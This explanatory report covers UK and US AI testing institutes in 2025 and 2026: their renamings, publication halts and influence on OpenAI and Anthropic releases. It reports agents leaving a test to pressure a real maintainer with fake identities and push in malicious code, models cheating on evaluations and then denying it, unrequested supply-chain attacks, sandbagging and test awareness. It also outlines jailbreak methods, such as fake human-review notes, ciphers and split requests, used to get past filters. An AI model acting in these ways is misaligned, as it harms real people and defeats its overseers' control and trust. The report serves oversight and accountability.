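UK AISI's most serious testing failure came in the last week of July 2026. Its staff were comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. To find out what a capable attacker could achieve, they gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of those runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

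In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases the margin between success and failure had been narrow and had depended on people being alert.

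The actions began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. They noticed it through general network monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

The test's design was part of the cause. OpenAI wrote that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not say how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. The institute conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

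According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was dealing with real people. If Mythos 5 thought everything was part of a game, the incident is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive people. But the person it tried to deceive was real, and an agent that can't tell a game from reality is also dangerous.

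OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported similar incidents in their own tests that month. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new models. That is a poor explanation for the British case, because the institute had no product to sell and published an account of its own mistakes. GitHub, where most of this happened, confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules and helped remove what the agent had left there.

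The institute's staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and they check that a challenge can be solved in the intended way. Real-time monitoring should detect and block an agent that goes out of bounds, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute also began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour and said it intended to have METR do an independent review.

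### Cheating, and tests that models recognise

A week before staff discovered the incident, the institute had published a warning about a milder form of the same behaviour. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reported that every model tested had tried to cheat on the institute's hacking evaluations at least some of the time. The institute defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When testers asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit it.

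Cheating makes scores harder to interpret. A model that reaches the goal by a forbidden route has shown some skill, but perhaps not the skill the test was meant to measure, so testers have to read the record of what the model did as well as check its score. When an attempt runs to millions of tokens, they need software to help them read it, which is why the institute has put effort into tools like Transect.

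The institute drew on earlier incidents for its next test of this behaviour. In September 2026, before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it put the model into a simulated internet, again with the hacking filters off. In 29.2% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that others rely on, but these attacks touched no real systems.

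An automatic reply in the set-up makes the result harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and the reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A critic could say that the testers had nearly given permission. The institute partly addressed this by rewriting the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

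The institute regards simulation awareness as the main limit on these findings. A model that notices signs of an artificial environment might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because it assumes its actions have no consequences.

Models can be good at spotting signs that they are being tested. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into an isolated test environment that was supposed to reveal little about its owner. Although the testers had already taken countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

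A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. If a model recognised a test for dangerous abilities and held back, its low score would be falsely reassuring. In 2025 the institute ran a game to compare ten methods of detecting this. No tester has a reliable general solution. Help Net Security quoted the institute as saying that spotting new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question".

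### A harder network

The Last Ones had no one defending it and lacked much of the security software that companies use. Models were also not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and it promised harder tests.

The hardest test so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The test simulates a company that does sensitive research. The company's network has much stronger security controls than the one in The Last Ones, and the builders planted no route through it for a model to find. The institute expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks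 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two models had succeeded on its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline.

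The people who built the test knew more than almost anyone about both the network and the models, but in their forecast they still underestimated how quickly models were improving. Two models now have perfect scores on Zero Energy, so it can no longer separate the strongest models from one another. The institute had the same trouble with its capture-the-flag tasks in May, and each replacement test takes longer to build than the last model took to appear.

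The result has substantial limits, which the institute explained at length. The developers' safeguards were off, and no person or AI system was responding to the attack. The testers had also turned off an important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The network had no real users and kept all its systems on its own premises, although most organisations now rely on cloud services. A set-up error also gave the models a head start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's explanation that the models began with "more access to internal systems" than intended, though still without login credentials. The next version will test separate starting positions outside and inside the network.

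This was the second serious set-up error the institute had disclosed in five months, after the faulty instructions in July. Realistic networks are hard to build, and mistakes in them can make a task look impossible, as in July, or make it easier, as in December. This time the agents had no internet access, so they could not reach real targets.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, wrote that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Both points are fair because companies' defences vary. A bank with a round-the-clock security team is safer than Zero Energy was, but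 a small firm with old, unmonitored servers probably isn't.

### Short deadlines and private methods

Long tests are hard to fit into the time before a launch. If one run takes nearly two days, a tester with a week needs enough computing to run many copies at once, and has little time to find out why the model failed. Nobody can build a network like Zero Energy after a new model arrives, so the institute has to guess months ahead what it will need to measure. Results can also go out of date quickly, as happened with the two versions of Mythos Preview, which were about a month apart.

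The institute usually replies that its results are a minimum. It said this about Zero Energy, where it thought better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the result. A minimum is useful for showing that a model has a dangerous ability, because a model that succeeds under poor conditions would presumably succeed under better ones. It is less useful for reassurance, especially after a hurried test.

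Secrecy is harder to defend, though there are good reasons for some of it. Published tasks are easy to game, and attackers could learn from published records of successful attempts. But outsiders then have to trust that the tasks are realistic and the marking is correct. UK AISI reduces the problem by publishing the number of attempts, the token limits and its own errors, which is more than many others do. Of the 61 published sources of test results that McFadyen and colleagues examined, including companies' system cards and public rankings, 42 did not state the token budget.

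Publishing such details doesn't replace having a second team repeat the work. The institutes have come closest to this by testing the same model together, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3. Since CAISI stopped publishing its test reports, readers outside government have had no comparable way to check its work on newer American models.

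## What changed when the institutes were renamed?

The British government renamed its institute in February 2025. The Trump administration renamed the American one in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026. Critics saw the removal of the word "safety" as a change of purpose, while defenders thought a new name was worth accepting to keep the work going. The table compares the official remits before and after each change.

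| Change | Dropped | Added | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, February 2025: "Safety" to "Security" | Bias and freedom of speech | A team on criminal misuse | Work on hacking, chemical and biological weapons; in practice, research on keeping AI under control |
| United States, June 2025: AI Safety Institute to CAISI | The stated aim of safety; authenticating AI-generated content; test environments for researchers | Assessing Chinese and other foreign models; opposing foreign regulation; American dominance of standards | Voluntary agreements, guidelines, and tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks |
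| United States, autumn 2026: CAISI to CAISSI | The words "artificial intelligence" | The words "Super Intelligence" | Almost the whole list of tasks, word for word |

### Britain drops bias

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), would study criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

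Bias had been part of the institute's brief since 2023, and the Ada Lovelace Institute objected when it was removed. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly can harm thousands of people without threatening national security. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still act on such cases, but the companies had not promised them the early access they promised the government institute.

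Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute's record before the renaming mostly supports them. Its best-documented pre-release tests, the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, did not cover bias, the topic that the government later dropped.

Kyle may also have had a diplomatic motive, though he didn't give one. Three days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The British institute depended on American companies for its models, and it had little to gain from a name the new administration disliked. If that was his reasoning, the benefit didn't last, because in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from the British.

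### Research on keeping control

Security work usually assumes a human attacker, while research on loss of control is about threats from the model itself. Kyle's announcement emphasized human misuse, so research on control seemed likely to be cut next.

The UK institute's safety research grew after the renaming. In April 2025, two months later, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. RepliBench found that models could already do many of the component tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating. A study like that takes more than two months to design and run, so it mainly shows that ministers didn't shelve work already under way.

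Later evidence is stronger. After the renaming, the institute appointed a head of alignment and raised money for outside research through its Alignment Project. When its staff tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, they measured how often the model attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, a risk that comes from the model's own conduct and doesn't require a criminal user.

Some research on AI's effects on society also continued after the renaming. The British institute published its large study of political persuasion ten months later, and it has studied whether chatbots mislead voters. Neither subject clearly falls under crime or weapons. The institute's work is therefore broader than its official remit suggests, with bias the main exception.

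The two kinds of risk also overlapped in July 2026, when an agent left the institute's own test and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. This was both a loss of control and an ordinary security incident, so even a body that studied only hacking would have had to investigate it.

### From safety to standards in Washington

The American institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that officials planned to give it that name in the coming days. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. Either officials removed "safety" very late or the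 draft was already out of date.

The institute had never regulated anyone, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so it had placed few limits on innovators. But Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

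The U.S. Department of Commerce asked the renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people adopt foreign models, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". It also wanted CAISI to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The new list of tasks leaves out two that the institute had in 2023, authenticating AI-generated content and providing test environments for researchers.

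Testing for national security risks continued. But NIST limits its focus to "demonstrable risks", and its examples are hacking and biological and chemical weapons. On a strict reading, this excludes loss of control until someone demonstrates that risk.

The biggest addition to the institute's work was on China, and members of both parties asked for it while the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. On 28 May 2025 John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the institute. According to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat*, they wanted it to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones and help companies prevent theft of their technology. They had been alarmed by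 R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, and they praised the institute's "unique technical expertise".

### Was safety abandoned?

The critics' case is strongest on the question of whom the institute serves. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research organisation that studies technology's social effects, argued that the old institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society as well as companies. The new one is "industry's primary point of contact". She feared that bias and discrimination would now get even less attention.

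However, Oduro's own account shows that the narrowing began under Biden. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, the first held to set up the institute, the organisers proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked them to have every group consider civil society's concerns, but they did not take up the idea, and the society group later became one on "Safety & Security". Over a decade, she writes, the favoured word moved from "ethical" to "trustworthy", "responsible", "safe" and finally "secure". On that reading, Lutnick extended a shift that was already under way.

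Britain told its institute not to work on bias, while the Trump administration kept the term but used it for its complaint that AI models were "woke". According to Capacity Media, Wired reported earlier in 2025 that officials had instructed the US institute's staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated. Officials also encouraged "America First" work, such as testing tools that could strengthen the country's position in AI.

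Defenders pointed to what had survived. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said that the institute's "core mission" continued under a new name and that this reflected bipartisan support. The argument that the new name saved the institute can't be proved, because nobody knows what Lutnick would have done if the name had stayed the same. But it is plausible, because Trump had revoked the order behind the institute in January and no statute protected it.

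Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer in July 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

The claim that the new name also kept the institute funded is weaker. Transformer put the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. Britain's institute had almost six times as much.

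### What CAISI published

The clearest case of published work following a new remit is the American institute's shift to reports on Chinese models. In 2024 it published joint reports with the British institute on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best-known assessments from the CAISI period are all of Chinese models, which they compare with American ones. Staff assessed three DeepSeek models in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and two more Chinese models that summer. They kept testing American models but stopped releasing reports on them outside government.

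CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included measurements that a safety institute would have had little reason to make. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level on 13 benchmarks, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The cost comparison is about competition, while the narrative test is closer to the old concern with misinformation, though it looked for misinformation from only one government.

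Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in the release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The benchmark results showed an American lead, but whether DeepSeek was "far behind" depended on the task, with the largest gaps in software and hacking. A reader who saw only the headline would have trouble telling Lutnick's comment from the staff's test results.

Some of NIST's other work was less political, including a guide to current practice in monitoring AI systems after deployment and a paper arguing that testers should state the statistical model they use to analyse evaluation results. CAISI also worked with organisations outside industry. It made a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and another to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase.

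The international network also dropped "safety" from the name it uses. Raimondo launched it as a network of AI safety institutes, and it now publishes as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### "Super Intelligence"

The American institute's latest name resulted from an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, hours after a White House lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Under it, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old term where the new one applies. According to the Hindustan Times, the change was meant to improve the public's opinion of the technology. The newspaper mentioned a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

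Order 14434 doesn't mention the institute, but NIST edited its main AI page the day after it was issued. That page, *Super intelligence* (2017), dates from 2017 but now has a 2026 title. The institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by 12 October, when CNA used the name. Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so someone also chose to put innovation ahead of standards.

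Almost nothing changed legally. The order defines "Super Intelligence" using the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a new definition. If Congress passed a broader or narrower one, it could change what agencies have to do.

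The mission list is nearly identical to the CAISI version, with "SI" replacing "AI". The Commerce Department's list had CAISI working on standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and the NIST list changes this to "NIST staff".

The new term is more awkward for NIST than for most agencies, because a standards agency's usefulness depends on people in different places measuring the same thing under the same name. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warned that federal language could diverge from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Foreign standards bodies are unlikely to adopt a term that most researchers reserve for machines far more capable than humans.

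### The halt in June 2026

The bigger change of 2026 came while the institute was still called CAISI. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's June order on AI. The Hindustan Times ran the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued its internal testing and its work with other agencies.

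Officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements themselves remained in force, as far as is publicly known. A national security memo that the White House published alongside the order named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

Cairncross could reasonably have argued that attackers can learn which model to obtain, and which tasks to give it, from a public report on a model with strong hacking skills. That argument is much weaker for a report on how well a model resists manipulation, which is information its users need. It also doesn't explain removing an announcement that three companies had agreed to testing.

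The decision also divided the administration. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought that the June order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's sources. OpenAI spoke up for CAISI in talks with officials. It might have done so because CAISI was a friendly tester, but it also had reason to prefer CAISI because security agencies could decide that a model was dangerous and delay its release, which CAISI had no record of doing. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, worried that too much testing by anyone would slow down new products.

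### What still came out

The halt was not complete. CAISI finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, and NIST published it on 17 July. That month the American and British institutes also published their preliminary findings on Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese. The officials may have exempted foreign models, whose weaknesses the White House had no reason to hide, or they may have relaxed the halt temporarily. No one has publicly confirmed either explanation.

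NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has a different tone from the DeepSeek release. According to the assessment, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it. Its overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Its protections did not stop it from helping a user develop software exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models did. But it seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

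CAISI's staff also rightly qualified the DeepSeek comparison by noting that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well it scores on resisting jailbreaks. CAISI opened with praise for a Chinese model, which an office bending its results to please the White House would probably not have done. This is some evidence that the technical work was still honest in July.

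NIST announced a separate testing platform that month. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division would give researchers a "sequestered" environment, where people whose systems are being tested can't access the test material. The 2023 plan had assigned the job of providing test environments to the safety institute, a different part of NIST.

In October CAISSI and two other agencies issued guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. That summer, agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute, and loss of control had become a "demonstrable" risk. The guidance is very close to the old idea of AI safety, because it covers what a developer should do when a model misbehaves before release.

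The same month, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had built with the institute, and reported the scores.

None of these publications replaces the missing reports. The guidance covers how companies should behave, the platform and the benchmark are tools, and the two assessments concern Chinese models. A hospital or bank choosing between American models would learn little from them about which one is safer. The government publishes that kind of information about cars, as the Associated Press pointed out in November. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests them and publishes the results.

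### Closer to the White House

The same Associated Press story, published in English as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, said the institute had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, given the October guidance, but accurate for assessments of American models. Congress had started asking about the missing reports in August. The two former officials who said the institute reported informally to a White House office spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the institute, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

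The arrangement seems to have developed over months. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the institute, CNA reported on 12 October. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the plan to move three of the institute's leaders to the White House. The two accounts differ on whose idea it was, and each side had an interest in its own version.

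Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or soften findings to suit the technology industry. No such case has become public. But officials have withheld reports and taken down an announcement, which is easier than editing a report because it leaves nothing for an expert to check. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, worried instead that treating model safety as a national security matter gave officials a justification for secrecy and pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

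The case for moving the institute closer to the president is that it would gain influence and money, and it needed more of both. Transformer found that the institute had only a marginal part in the administration's decisions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, although it had apparently tested the model days before the government took it offline. Staff who report to the White House might at least be present when such decisions are made. The White House can ask for more money, but Congress decides. In June 2026 a House committee worked on a bill that would set the institute's funding at $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. That amount did not depend on whom the institute reported to.

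More influence would also benefit the public less if the findings stayed secret. An institute is independent if it can report unwelcome results without a politician overruling it. The American institute has failed to meet that standard since June 2026. The British one has done better. Ministers chose its name and cut bias from its remit, and they refuse to say which models it receives. But it published a detailed account of its own failed test in the summer of 2026, and in December it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network.

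## Did their findings change what companies released?

The institutes' findings have led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair the safeguards around several models, in some cases before launch. There is no public record of a company delaying, narrowing or cancelling a release because of what either institute found. Nearly all the evidence for the repairs comes from the companies, which gain from looking responsive, and from governments, which gain from showing that their institutes are useful. It is easier to believe that the faults existed than that the repairs were thorough, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

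### Faults that companies fixed

Most of the detail comes from three company documents. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* both came out on 12 September 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* came out on 9 July 2026.

| What the institute tested | Tester | When it found faults | What the company changed | Who reports it |
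|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | After release | Closed two security holes | OpenAI |
| Biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | UK AISI | From May, through both launches | Product settings, enforcement and filters | OpenAI |
| Filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Both institutes | Before and after release | Patched some faults and redesigned the safeguards | Anthropic |
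| Hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6, 2026 | UK AISI | Before release | Worked to block the attacks it had received | OpenAI |

The clearest case of a finding leading to a fix is ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI's staff found two security flaws in it, but at first thought its other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day.

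But this repair came after release. Early access to the product had helped CAISI's staff learn how the system worked, though they attacked the version already on sale. The launch and the joint work both took place in July 2025, so users were probably exposed for weeks at most.

UK AISI started earlier. From May 2025 it attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which described faults in the product's configuration that let dangerous material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI doesn't date the individual fixes, so outsiders can't count how many came before a launch, but some very probably did, because the testing began two months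 before ChatGPT Agent was released.

According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, building an attack that worked across many requests took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably be banned before succeeding. The testers couldn't check this because OpenAI had turned off account bans to let them work.

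Anthropic asked the institutes to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to spot and block jailbreaks. Testers found that a note falsely claiming human review could get material past the filters entirely. They also hid requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak encoded a harmful exchange so that Anthropic's usual detection missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of weakness, the most substantial change that either company credits to government testers. But it credits "government red-teamers" in general, without saying which country's institute found what or which faults they found before release.

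NIST wrote that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements, but it referred readers to the two companies' posts for the details. Its statement is therefore not independent confirmation of the companies' accounts.

British officials have given larger but vaguer totals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the ministry's annual report for 2025 to 2026, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that its testing had found "a large number" of them, according to Parallel Parliament. These totals don't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed or how serious they were. The government did claim, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the institute was helping companies to "identify and fix vulnerabilities before their AI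 systems are widely used". "Before their AI systems are widely used" would also cover vulnerabilities fixed soon after launch.

In DSIT's annual report, the ministry's top official, Emran Mian, summarised the institute's year by listing the number of models it tested, its access agreements, its Trends Report and its staff growth, but didn't mention repairs. In its review of the year's performance, the ministry named the Trends Report as the institute's key achievement.

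### GPT-5.6 from test to launch

OpenAI published an unusually full account of the testing of GPT-5.6, including a result unfavourable to the company. UK AISI attacked the model's safeguards over several rounds. OpenAI gave the testers information that a real attacker would not have: the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how the filters had labelled each message.

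In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests. Developing one often took only hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full skill on public hacking benchmarks. Some of the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding a weakness in software and building an attack on it. By OpenAI's own reasoning, universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind because attackers can reuse them. The company argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new trick for each one will soon find it too much work.

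OpenAI improved the system after the institute's reports. It wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" it had received. It made a more definite claim about the findings of four private testing firms, saying it had dealt with all of them before launch. The institute expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. OpenAI still made the model broadly available, and said it would keep working with the institute, including on further tests of GPT-5.6.

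Each round of testing partly checked the repairs made since the last one, and the institute got past the safeguards every time. OpenAI describes no further round after its final repairs. It writes that its general practice is to retest reported jailbreaks, but in those retests the company judges its own repairs.

OpenAI could have given more evidence, as it did for an attack it had found itself. It used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Under the best attack it found, a model solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards' blocking turned off, 10% with the original safeguards in place, and none after further repairs. There are no such before-and-after figures for the institute's jailbreaks. Even a success rate of zero would show only that those particular attacks had stopped working, and the institute expected others like them.

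The episode supports the main argument for an outside tester. OpenAI had its own large search and four private firms looking for the same kind of fault, yet the institute still found jailbreaks that the company had to fix. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had given dates for the institute's rounds of testing, because the institute may have found some of these jailbreaks before the other testers had finished.

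OpenAI argued that releasing GPT-5.6 widely would give defenders time to repair their systems, because the model was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. It also relied on several layers of protection, including account bans, so that one failure alone would not cause severe harm. Its monitoring system caught only about 81% of the cases in a deliberately difficult hacking test. Even if the case for release was sound, the institute's finding appears to have led to repairs but had no visible effect on the decision to launch.

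### Delays and cancelled releases

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small number of companies on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the general release. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026), this restricted preview was part of the company's dealings with the US government. The extra days may have given OpenAI time to work on the British jailbreaks, but nobody has cited the jailbreaks as the reason for the restriction.

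OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August after the model reached "critical" hacking abilities during safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's own risk framework. Nothing public connects the delay to an institute's result.

UK AISI found a serious fault in GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In simulation, the model carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked to. OpenAI released the model, and UK AISI published its finding on 28 September.

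Sceptics could reasonably cite this as a serious warning that did not stop a launch, although the institute did not publicly call for OpenAI to halt the release. According to Help Net Security, the institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour, and that developers might also need to isolate and monitor the model. It also warned that isolation and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards because of the test, but neither side has described such a change.

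On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The model was withheld on safety grounds, which is what supporters of public testing hope for, but this doesn't count as an effect of either institute because OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself.

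The institute had found the same kind of fault in the earlier model, and OpenAI may well have looked harder for it in GPT-6.1 as a result. But the company had other reasons to look. In July its agents had broken out of one of its own tests and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Those incidents would have been enough to make OpenAI test for this fault even without a warning from the British institute.

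A government forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, but according to Transformer, the American institute played only a marginal role in the decision.

Institute findings may have delayed some launches without the public knowing. Companies rarely give every reason for moving a launch date, and an institute that wants to keep its access will not boast about causing a delay. But OpenAI and Anthropic have publicised fixes that followed government tests, and announcing a delay for the same reason would also make them look responsible. The lack of any such announcement is modest evidence that institute findings seldom, if ever, delay a launch.

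### Influence that nobody can see

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that its main effect comes before the tests begin. A company that expects skilled outsiders to attack its model will prepare for them, and the faults it fixes in advance never appear in a report. This is plausible, and the companies' own writing offers some support for it. Anthropic credits the institutes with questioning its assumptions about what evidence it needs, how it monitors a released model and how quickly it can respond. Their questions showed the company where the evidence behind its threat models might be too weak.

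The institutes have also affected how companies run tests. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August 2026 that OpenAI's models had gone out of bounds during the institute's own exercise. In its published response, OpenAI promised clearer procedures for reporting such incidents and said it would bring together national institutes, independent testers and other AI companies to agree on safer practices.

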